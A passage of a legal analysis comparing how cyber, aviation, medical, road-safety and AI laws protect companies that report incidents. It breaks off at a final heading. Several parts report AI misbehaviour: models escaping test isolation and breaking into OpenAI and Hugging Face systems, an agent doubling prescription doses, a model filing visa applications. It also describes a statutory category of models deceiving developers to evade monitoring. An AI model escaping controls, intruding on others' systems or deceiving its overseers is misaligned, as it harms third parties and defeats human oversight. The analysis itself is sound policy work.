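The bar comes from the right against self-incrimination. In 1981, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the law could compel a bankrupt man to answer questions about his finances, even if the answers revealed a crime, because his creditors needed the information. But the court also held that prosecutors could not use his answers to convict him. Breach notifications pose the same problem, because a company can be fined for not reporting a breach, but its report may supply the evidence for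 a different fine.

This reasoning also explains why the German rule does not stop civil claims. The right protects people from having to help the state punish them, and compensation is not a punishment. In the 1981 case, the answers were meant to help the creditors. Customers of the online shop can therefore use the notification they received to claim compensation under the GDPR, and sections 42 and 43 do not prevent a civil court from reading it.

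The scope of the bar is less clear. If a notification leads an inspector to the unprotected database, the shop would argue that the authority cannot use what the inspector found, because using it would make the bar worthless. The authority would answer that the database existed independently of the notification. Critics also argue that the rule for fines conflicts with EU law, because it weakens penalties that the GDPR requires to be effective. Companies also have a weaker claim to the right against self-incrimination than people do. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must give competition investigators facts and documents, but that investigators cannot force it to admit a violation.

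American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so their protection depends entirely on what Congress and the states give them.

| | 2015 Act (US) | 2022 Act (US) | NIS2 Article 23(1) (EU) | Sections 42(4) and 43(4) (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents liability for the act of reporting | Yes, with conditions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prevents liability for the incident | No | No | No | No |
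| Keeps the report out of private lawsuits | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stops regulators from penalising the company on the basis of the report | Partly | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes, unless the company consents |
| Keeps the report from the public | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |

### An AI agent breaks into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that Hugging Face described an intrusion by an autonomous agent that reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials. Cybersecurity law treats the two companies' reports quite differently.

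Hugging Face could use the 2015 Act to tell other companies how the agent got in and which credentials it took. OpenAI could probably share the agent's methods too. Legis1, a legislative news service, notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, but its definition of a threat depends on what happens to a computer system and does not require a human attacker.

OpenAI's report would be most useful if it also explained why the isolation failed. Suppose an engineer had warned that the controls were weak and the company had run the test anyway. Disclosing the warning might help other developers avoid the same mistake, but no one needs it to identify the threat, so it may not count as an indicator. If it doesn't, OpenAI would share it without the Act's protection.

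If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the intrusion, the 2015 Act would not help OpenAI, because the Act's immunity covers only the sharing of information about the attack. Hugging Face could use as evidence anything OpenAI had shared. The Act also lets the government use indicators to prosecute computer fraud, which is a bigger concern for the company that ran the agent than for the company the agent attacked.

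Once the 2022 Act's final rule takes effect, Hugging Face might have to report an intrusion like this one to CISA, if the incident is substantial and the company meets the rule's tests for size and sector. Its customers could not use that report in a suit over lost data.

OpenAI might have to report only part of the incident, because the proposed rule would apply to incidents that a company has "experienced". OpenAI experienced the compromise of its own research infrastructure, though it might argue about whether its own model acted without authority there. It would probably have no duty to report the intrusion into Hugging Face, which it did not experience in the ordinary sense of the word. If it reported that intrusion voluntarily, the report should get the same protection as a required one. Hugging Face's lawyers could not obtain the report, but they could demand the agent's logs and the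 test instructions, and question the engineers who ran the test.

**The same intrusion in Germany.** If the agent had instead broken into a German cloud company and copied its customers' personal data, the company would have to send notifications under both NIS2 and the GDPR. Article 23(1) of NIS2 would protect it from extra liability for sending the NIS2 notification. The German use bar would stop the data protection authority from using the GDPR notification to fine the company unless the company consented to that use. Its customers could still claim compensation.

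These European rules would protect the AI developer much less. NIS2 requires organisations to report incidents that affect their own services, and the German use bar covers notifications that the GDPR requires. If a developer reported what its agent had done to someone else's system, that report might not be either kind of notification.

The difference arises because legislators wrote these laws with victims in mind. A hacked company may have been careless, but it usually has an attacker to blame, and the government needs its help to find that attacker. When an AI agent causes the harm, the company that knows most about the failure is often the one responsible for the agent. According to Constantin (2026), *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, the White House task force was still treating the two situations as separate problems in November. It discussed reporting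 standards for AI developers, and legal protection for banks, energy companies and emergency services that report attacks. The presidential memo on voluntary reporting followed a month later.

Most AI incidents do not involve an intrusion. When Calder's agent doubled the dose on fourteen prescriptions, it was working on orders it had permission to process, so there was no cybersecurity threat or cyber incident for the American statutes to cover. NIS2 defines incidents more broadly, to include accidents that compromise the integrity of data, and a misread prescription might just fit. But Calder would also have to be in a sector the directive regulates, and even then Article 23(1) would not stop Ms Reyes from obtaining its report.

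## Have protections for safety reports in aviation, medicine and road transport held up in court?

Courts have had little chance to test the 2022 cyber law's protections, since nobody has to report under it yet. Airlines, hospitals and road authorities have fought in court over their safety reports for decades, with mixed results.

### Pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme to collect reports of near misses from the whole industry.

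Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. Within months, the FAA arranged for the reports to go instead to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA deletes names and other identifying details from each report. It returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped as a receipt, and keeps no copy. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and may not use them, or anything derived from them, to punish a violation.

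This protection does not cover reports of crimes and accidents. NASA leaves the names on these reports and sends those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Filing a report can also spare a pilot a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who meets these conditions:

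- The violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he should have noticed it.

These protections don't stop a private lawsuit. A plaintiff who asked NASA for a report would get one without a name on it, which is a practical obstacle, but she could still ask the airline for any copy it had kept.

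### Two rulings on airlines' own reports

Airlines keep the safety reports that their employees submit through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The reports describe mistakes and hazards, and a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews them. The FAA is lenient with employees who report, and in return it learns about errors it would probably never have discovered.

The first major test followed the crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, which killed 159 people. The families' lawyers asked for 23 documents from American's safety reporting programme. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia* (1997), Judge Marcus refused to apply the self-critical analysis privilege, which covers in-house reviews, because the pilots had written these reports for a committee that included outsiders.

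He then created a new privilege specifically for ASAP reports. He reasoned that the airline, the pilots, the FAA and the public all had good reasons to want candour. The families would lose little, he thought, because without a privilege pilots might stop writing the reports and there would be nothing to obtain. But he made the privilege qualified, so the families could overcome it by showing in detail that they needed a document and could not get the information elsewhere. For example, he said, earlier reports showing that American knew about hazards on the way into Cali might be vital to a claim of wilful misconduct.

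Comair relied on this ruling after one of its jets crashed on take-off at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains why the airline lost. Comair conceded that no statute gave the reports a privilege, but asked the court to find one in a law that stops the FAA from releasing voluntary safety information. It argued that the programme would "wither and die" without the privilege. The court answered that the law applied to release to the general public, and that the FAA's own regulations allowed disclosure under a court order. It let the families have the reports on condition that they kept them confidential, and told Comair to take its concerns to the FAA or Congress. The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union had already taken Comair's side, according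 to Claims Journal (2008).

The reports could also go before a jury. In *Hebert et al v. Comair, Inc. et al* (2009), the same judge, Judge Forester, held admissible four reports that the captain and first officer of the Lexington flight had filed about earlier events. Comair had argued that those events were too different to be relevant. The plaintiffs wanted to use the reports to prove that Comair already knew about its pilots' mistakes and gaps in their training, which is the use of voluntary reports that companies fear most. In one report, the first officer, who was on the fifth day of a trip, wrote that pilots need more vigilance at the end of a long one.

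Comair settled nearly all the passengers' cases, so it is hard to tell how much the reports added to what it paid. Insurance Journal's *$7 Million Awarded to 1 Victim's Family in 2006 Comair Plane Crash* (2009) covers the only case to reach trial. The jury awarded $7.1 million in compensatory damages, and the court left punitive damages, for which Comair's earlier knowledge would matter more, to a separate jury.

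Later courts have agreed with the Lexington ruling. In *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al* (2013), which followed a 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people, Judge Skretny ordered the airline to hand over its ASAP reports. He pointed out that Congress had considered pilots' reluctance to report but had not given ASAP reports the special protection it gave cockpit voice recordings, which a judge must review privately before deciding whether a fair trial requires their disclosure. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, has asked legislators for an ASAP rule modelled on the one for recordings.

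Congress has instead strengthened the public-records exemption. A 2012 statute, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, bars the FAA from releasing such reports to the public. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* record that in 2024 Congress extended an older ban on disclosure to third parties that receive information from the FAA, and told the agency to review its rules for ASAP and other voluntary programmes.

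The programme survived, and sixteen years after Lexington it was still important enough for Congress to name in a statute, though pilots may write less frankly than they would with a privilege. One likely reason is that the people who write the reports do not pay the damages. A pilot mainly wants to keep his licence, and the FAA's leniency helps him do that. An AI company that reports its own failure would also have to pay any damages, so it has more reason than a pilot to worry about lawsuits.

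### What a jury can learn from crash investigators

Congress barred the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages over something the report mentions (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)). The rule keeps the NTSB out of disputes over liability, and it binds both sides. Investigators mostly blamed the two pilots for the Comair crash at Lexington, but the families could not show a jury that finding. Comair could not use any part of the report that helped it either.

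The Board does not object, however, to the use of its investigators' factual reports in court. Its regulations, in the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, separate these from the Board's own later report, which gives the probable cause of the accident. A plaintiff can therefore show the jury the investigators' measurements of the wreckage or the data from the flight recorder, and pay her own expert to explain what went wrong.

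According to a newsletter from Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law firm, two appeals court decisions from the 1980s allowed the use of factual passages from the Board's reports, but later decisions from the same courts follow the strict wording of the statute. Litigants seldom need the barred reports, because investigators put the facts in a separate document.

### Aviation reports in the European Union

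In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report serious hazards within 72 hours, and allows them to report lesser ones. Article 15 forbids national authorities and aviation organisations to use the reports to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than safety. Article 16 forbids employers to punish staff for what they report, and bars governments from bringing proceedings over unintentional violations they learn of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law takes precedence over it.

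The EU's Court of Justice read the confidentiality rule broadly in *RTL Nederland* (2024). Dutch journalists had asked their government for information about reports connected with Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. The court held that neither the public nor the press has a right to such information in any form.

The regulation is less clear about whether injured passengers can use safety reports in civil lawsuits, since it creates no express privilege there. It requires aviation authorities to agree in advance with justice authorities on how to balance the needs of the courts against the supply of safety information, so the protection may vary from country to country.

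### Hospitals and "patient safety work product"

American hospitals have the kind of statute that Comair lacked. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, mostly because of faulty systems rather than reckless staff. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies can send information about errors to a patient safety organization, a federally listed outside body that studies errors from many providers and recommends improvements.

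The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes:

- reports and analyses that a provider prepares for a patient safety organization and actually sends to it;
- material that the organization develops itself;
- records of the provider's deliberations within its "patient safety evaluation system", its process for collecting and analysing information for the organization.

All of this is privileged in federal and state courts, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks it in identifiable form can be fined. The Act does not protect medical records, billing records or anything else the provider keeps separately from the evaluation system. Sending a copy of an ordinary record to the organization does not make it privileged.

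In 2012 an Illinois appeals court applied the Act to stop a state regulator from getting Walgreens' reports of medication errors by its pharmacists. Ms Reyes's pharmacy could likewise protect its own analysis of her double dose. Calder could not protect the report it sent to a federal agency, because Calder is a software company and the agency is not a patient safety organization.

### Records that state law also requires

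Hospitals have had trouble protecting safety reports because states already required them to keep records of accidents. *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) concerned Luvetta Goff, who died after elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A nurse filed an incident report in the hospital's evaluation system the same day, and Goff's estate asked for it. A lower court had limited the privilege under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act to passages of self-examination. Justice Scott rejected that limit in his opinion because the Act also covers data. But he found that the nurse's report was not protected, because Kentucky regulations required hospitals to keep incident reports in the regular course of business, and putting a required record into the protected system did not make it privileged.

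Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Florida's voters had amended the state constitution in 2004 to let patients see records of "any adverse medical incident", including incidents involving other patients. The family of a woman who suffered a severe neurological injury asked for such records, and the hospital claimed the federal privilege for reports it had sent to its patient safety organization. The court held that the privilege did not cover the reports, because state law required the hospital to create and keep them. It also held that the federal Act that created the privilege did not override patients' right under the state constitution.

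If every court followed *Charles*, the privilege would cover little in states with demanding reporting laws. But several courts have taken the opposite view, some before *Charles* and some after. In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), the Kentucky Supreme Court noted that less than a majority had agreed with the reasoning in *Tibbs*, so that reasoning was not binding. It held that a court has no reason to look inside the protected system if the hospital meets its state duties with separate documents.

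The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, took a similar view in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024). Tara Loux, a surgeon, said her hospital had fired her over surgical errors but kept other doctors who also made them, and she wanted its files on those doctors. The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce the files because it had used them for its own quality reviews as well as for reporting. The appeals court found that the Act does not require a document to have only one purpose, and looked instead at where the hospital had developed and kept the files. BayCare filled in Florida's mandatory accident forms on the state's website and stored its copies outside the protected database, so it had never used the protected files to satisfy the state. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024) reports that the trial judge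 then reconsidered and held the files privileged.

This gives hospitals an advantage over companies that report cyberattacks. The 2022 cyber law protects preparatory records only if the company created them for the "sole purpose" of reporting. The Eleventh Circuit held that the 2005 Act has no such requirement, so a hospital can use its protected analysis to retrain staff or discipline a surgeon and still keep it privileged.

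Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled on the privilege for safety reports again in December 2025, after a patient fell in hospital and sued. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* describes the ruling as clearly separating routine reports for regulators from privileged safety work. The court held that the hospital's root cause analysis was privileged. Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision* gives as reasons, among others, that the document was an analysis and that the hospital had prepared it for a patient safety organization and sent it there. Capital One lost protection for its forensic report partly because it would have commissioned one anyway. Under the 2005 Act, that argument alone would not have defeated the hospital's claim of privilege.

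### Reports that are not admissions

Medical device makers get much weaker protection. They must report to the Food and Drug Administration, generally within 30 days, after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They may not yet know whether the device was at fault, so under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 803.16, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the company caused the event, and the company may deny that the report is an admission.

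A plaintiff can still obtain the report and offer it as evidence. The regulation helps the company explain to the jury that it reported a suspicion because the law required it to. It helps less if the plaintiff uses the report only to prove that the company had notice.

Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries from devices, but under 21 U.S.C. 360i, nobody may use a hospital's report in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew that it was false. If an infusion pump gives a patient an overdose, the hospital and the manufacturer may send the agency nearly identical reports, but the patient's lawyer can show the jury only the manufacturer's.

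### Dangerous roads and automated cars

The US Supreme Court has upheld a privilege for road authorities. States and counties have to identify dangerous intersections to get federal money for them, and they feared that crash victims would use the lists in court, so Congress barred the use of this information in discovery or as evidence. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State asked for the county's records of earlier crashes there. Before she died, the county had applied for federal money to improve the intersection, and it got the money three weeks after her death.

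The Court ruled unanimously that the law was constitutional and protected the information the county had collected for its application. But the law did not protect the original accident reports, which the sheriff had written for police work. The husband could get those from the sheriff, even though the county's road department could refuse to hand over its copies.

Companies that make or operate automated cars have no such privilege. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required them to report crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. Companies can also get into trouble for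 leaving facts out of a report, as the robotaxi company Cruise did.

The agency publishes most of the data in downloadable spreadsheets. Companies can ask it to withhold the written description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. This is a limited exemption from public-records disclosure, and the order does not make the reports privileged or bar their use in court.

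A plaintiff's lawyer can search the spreadsheets for crashes like the client's, cite them in the complaint as proof of notice and then demand the withheld descriptions in discovery. The company will reply that the crashes were not substantially similar, and that the totals are a poor measure of safety without the number of miles driven. The objection to the totals is fair. In the first release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance, but it had an unusually large number of cars with such a system on the road. Those cars also automatically sent Tesla crash data that some competitors had no means of collecting, so good monitoring made its record look worse by comparison.

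### Why some protections held

Nearly all the reports that stayed out of damages suits were protected by a statute that expressly mentioned discovery or evidence. In the cases after Cali, airlines lost despite strong policy arguments and their regulator's support, because judges treated the lack of a statute as Congress's decision not to protect the reports. An AI company that relies on an agency's promise of confidentiality is in much the same position as Comair.

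Sending a report to a separate recipient helps only if the law gives that recipient a special status. NASA's role protects pilots from the FAA because NASA cannot punish them and does not keep their names. Sending an analysis to a patient safety organization is part of what makes it privileged. But in the Cali crash litigation, the self-critical analysis privilege failed because outsiders would read the reports.

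Even under a good statute, companies lost when they mixed protected reports with ordinary records. BayCare kept its files confidential because it had maintained two systems, and the NTSB avoids most disputes by writing two kinds of report. Keeping records separate takes planning and staff. Calder put everything into one two-page report. Under a law like the 2005 Act, it would have had to leave the test results and order logs in its ordinary files, where Ms Reyes could get them, and put only its analysis of the failure in the protected report. It would have had to set up that system before 3 March.

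## What protection does a company now get for reporting an AI incident?

A company that reports an AI incident gets much less protection than a hospital that reports a medical error. California keeps the report from journalists, and federal agencies may soon treat some companies that report more leniently. But neither California nor the European Union gives the report a privilege or a bar on its use in litigation, of the kind that has kept hospital and road-safety records out of damages suits.

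### California's public-records exemption

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

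The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

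Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high. A single incident must risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short. So would a model that put hundreds of people at risk in separate incidents.

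Most AI incidents therefore fall outside the act. Calder is not a frontier developer. Even if it were, the act probably would not cover the overdose, because the agent misread an order rather than escaping anyone's control.

Suppose instead that a frontier developer loses control of a model in a warehouse, and a robot the model operates breaks a worker's arm. The developer must report this. Section 22757.13(f) exempts the report from the California Public Records Act, so neither a journalist nor the worker's lawyer can get it from the state with a records request. The lawyer can still demand the developer's own copy in discovery, because the Act provides that it does not affect the discovery rights of people in a lawsuit.

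The developer has one other possible argument in state court. California lets a public agency withhold information that its employees acquired in confidence, if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. But this privilege belongs to the agency, so the developer could only ask the Office of Emergency Services to claim it.

SB 53 does not bar regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before they do, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they need not consider the developer's legal exposure. A federal agency that received a copy would handle public records requests for it under federal law, so California's exemption would not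 bind the agency.

Developers' greatest protection is how little the state requires them to report. The form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can comply without explaining the cause or revealing what its managers knew. A plaintiff therefore gets less useful information from the form than Calder's two pages would provide, but the state also learns less about the incident.

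A developer that voluntarily reports more than it has to may lose some of this protection. The exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, and a near miss is usually not one. If a developer reported a near miss to the office anyway, the office might need another ground for refusing to release the report.

### Other records that SB 53 creates

The act also protects employees who tell the authorities that their company failed to report an incident, so a developer that stays silent risks being reported by its own staff. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million).

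Large developers must also let certain safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must update the board on these warnings every quarter. LawAI welcomes the updates because they give directors an accurate picture of what employees fear. The updates may also make punitive damages easier to win. California allows such damages against a corporation only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct, approved it or consciously disregarded the danger. Companies often argue that the warning never reached anyone that senior. That is hard to argue when the board is briefed every quarter, and a plaintiff can usually demand the briefing papers.

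SB 53 adds to the duties under other laws and does not limit existing rights or remedies, so the injured warehouse worker can sue whether or not the developer reported on time.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to make it more like California's law. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027. It gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred, and it sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

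New York's shorter deadline could hurt a company in court. After 72 hours a company often has only a first guess at the cause of an incident, and a plaintiff can later show the jury that guess as the company's own statement. If the guess was wrong, the company has to explain why its account changed. New York's act does not make the report privileged or bar its use in a private suit. California's 15 days leave more time to get the facts right, and its act expressly lets a developer amend a report, although the first version would still exist. Illinois has since adopted its own frontier AI law.

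### What a report admits under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. One, in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models that can do many kinds of task. Since August 2025, these providers have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for failing to do so.

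Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Providers must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so Article 73 has little practical effect for now.

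Both duties apply at a much lower level of harm than California's. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, even if the AI caused it only indirectly, for example by misleading a doctor. Ms Reyes's overdose could qualify as a serious incident. But if Calder's agent counted as a medical device, Calder would report the injury mainly under the EU's rules for medical devices.

Article 73 also requires a provider to investigate promptly and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A company that wanted to install a fix within a week, as Calder did, would have to inform the regulator first if the fix could erase signs of what went wrong. A claimant can also ask a court to order the company to disclose the evidence it preserves for the regulator.

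The Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI states in its safety chapter that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A court can still read the report and find fault based on the facts in it, as it can under the similar American rule for makers of medical devices. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A national court hearing a damages claim does not have to follow it.

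The code asks for far more than California's form. Signatories have to describe the chain of events and the harm, analyse the root cause, and report any patterns they noticed before the incident that might be connected to it, such as data on near misses. A court would treat those patterns as evidence of what the company knew, though claimants under the new EU product liability rules do not need to prove knowledge. The root-cause analysis may help these claimants more, by identifying the defect.

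Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. The act has no equivalent to the clause in the EU's cybersecurity directive that prevents notification alone from increasing liability. However, when national authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company itself told them about the violation, which can count in its favor.

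### The White House makes reporting "mandatory"

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

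A statement by White House officials cannot create a legal duty unless a statute gives them the power to impose one, and the officials did not follow their statement with new rules. Stan reports that Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, will build a system through which AI companies can give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. The companies also signed an accord in September with the president, who has called it "morally binding".

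Ignoring the statement would therefore not in itself break the law. A company might still face consequences for not reporting, because several AI developers want government contracts and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the task force's leaders. A company that complied would get no protection in return, because the statement, as Axios reported it, set out duties for companies but contained no promises to them.

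### The October practices

A week later, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) gave developers more detailed advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for what most people call AI. The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The last three are to coordinate with affected people and organisations, notify the government and share information publicly.

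The practices concern uninstructed breaches of an operator's controls, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission. A breach does not count if the agent was following malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because the agencies treat the agent as having been instructed. The definition fits Calder's case poorly, since its agent performed its assigned task incorrectly.

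Agency guidance cannot create an immunity or a privilege, so a company that follows all ten practices is as exposed to lawsuits as before. Following them can even add to the evidence against it. A developer is supposed to score the severity of incidents and near misses, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report problems, all of which produce dated records of what the company knew.

Ignoring the practices also carries risks, because courts often let plaintiffs offer voluntary safety guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do. One practice is for developers to design their security on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If an agent later breaks into another company's network through a badly configured server, the agent's developer will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen this, because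 three federal agencies had told the whole industry to expect it.

The practices could also become binding in California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this route would violate California law if it failed to meet the federal standard. The October document is voluntary and might not qualify, but a later version could.

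### From a warning to an offer

By November the task force was urging agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The task force argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date now that AI has made attacks more dangerous. It also asked for clearer and less repetitive reporting rules.

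Accounts differ on which companies the advice was meant for. The think tank described relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, presents the advice as protection for AI companies that disclose their own critical incidents, and as a reversal of the October warning. The think tank's version is more likely to be right because, according to EconoTimes, at its 12 November meeting the task force treated standards for AI developers separately from reports by companies under attack.

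The president's memorandum of 7 December turned the advice into an instruction. It orders agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). They must then take whatever lawful steps are needed to encourage companies to share information with the government and each other, including, Stan reports, information about incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose.

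It is not clear when companies' protection would start or how long it would last. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes a memo that covers the next year, as a stopgap in case Congress does not renew the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats. A South Korean news report, 정's *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (2026), instead describes 12 months as the time agencies have to prepare their measures. If the South Korean report is correct, a company that reports this winter may be relying on a policy its regulator has not yet written.

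The memorandum may also not cover the kind of event that led to the October warning. It deals with cybersecurity, and according to a State Department official, the visa applications were submitted through a public web form without compromising any of the department's systems. A developer whose agent fills in forms it should have left alone may therefore not qualify for the leniency it might get for a cybersecurity incident, such as its agent breaking into a hospital's network.

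A company may also have trouble showing that its report was voluntary. In October the task force told AI companies that disclosure was not voluntary, and in December the president offered leniency to companies that disclose voluntarily. A developer that reports a break-in by its own agent would want to argue that the October statement had no legal force, so its report was voluntary. It would probably be right about the law, but it would be making the argument to officials who had told it the opposite.

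### What the president can promise

Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a hospital network in January 2027 and copies patient records, and the developer promptly tells the government. The president has considerable influence over the federal government's response because he supervises the executive agencies, which have wide discretion over which violations to pursue. Courts rarely order an agency to bring a case it has decided to drop. So the developer's federal regulator could announce that it will not penalise companies for what they report, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does for pilots.

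An agency can also help keep the report from the public. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information a company customarily keeps private, at least if the government has assured the company of privacy. An agency that promises confidentiality in writing therefore strengthens its case for refusing a journalist's request.

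The hospital and its patients can still sue. Their claims come mostly from state law, which a president cannot set aside by memorandum. In 2005, President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican citizens so that the United States would comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state's courts, because it is up to Congress to turn an international obligation of this kind into domestic law. A memorandum telling courts to dismiss negligence suits against companies that report incidents would have even weaker legal support, since no treaty is involved.

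State attorneys general are also free to act, because they enforce state consumer protection and privacy laws and do not answer to the president. If a federal agency passed them the developer's report, the memorandum could not stop them from using it.

More than a decade ago, a commentary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, noted in discussing an earlier presidential order on cybersecurity that the executive branch cannot by itself indemnify companies or exempt what they share from the Freedom of Information Act. Its author expected companies to hold back from sharing information until they had both protections. The new memorandum has the same limit, so if the 2015 law expires, the memorandum cannot replace that law's immunity or antitrust exemption in private lawsuits.

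Even the promise of federal leniency may not last. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could pursue the January 2027 break-in until January 2032. A new president will take office in January 2029 and could withdraw the policy immediately. The company would then argue that it had relied on the promise, but courts very rarely hold the federal government to informal assurances. A developer that wants more certainty needs a signed agreement with the agency, which would cover only that developer's case and bind only the two parties.

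### What Congress is considering

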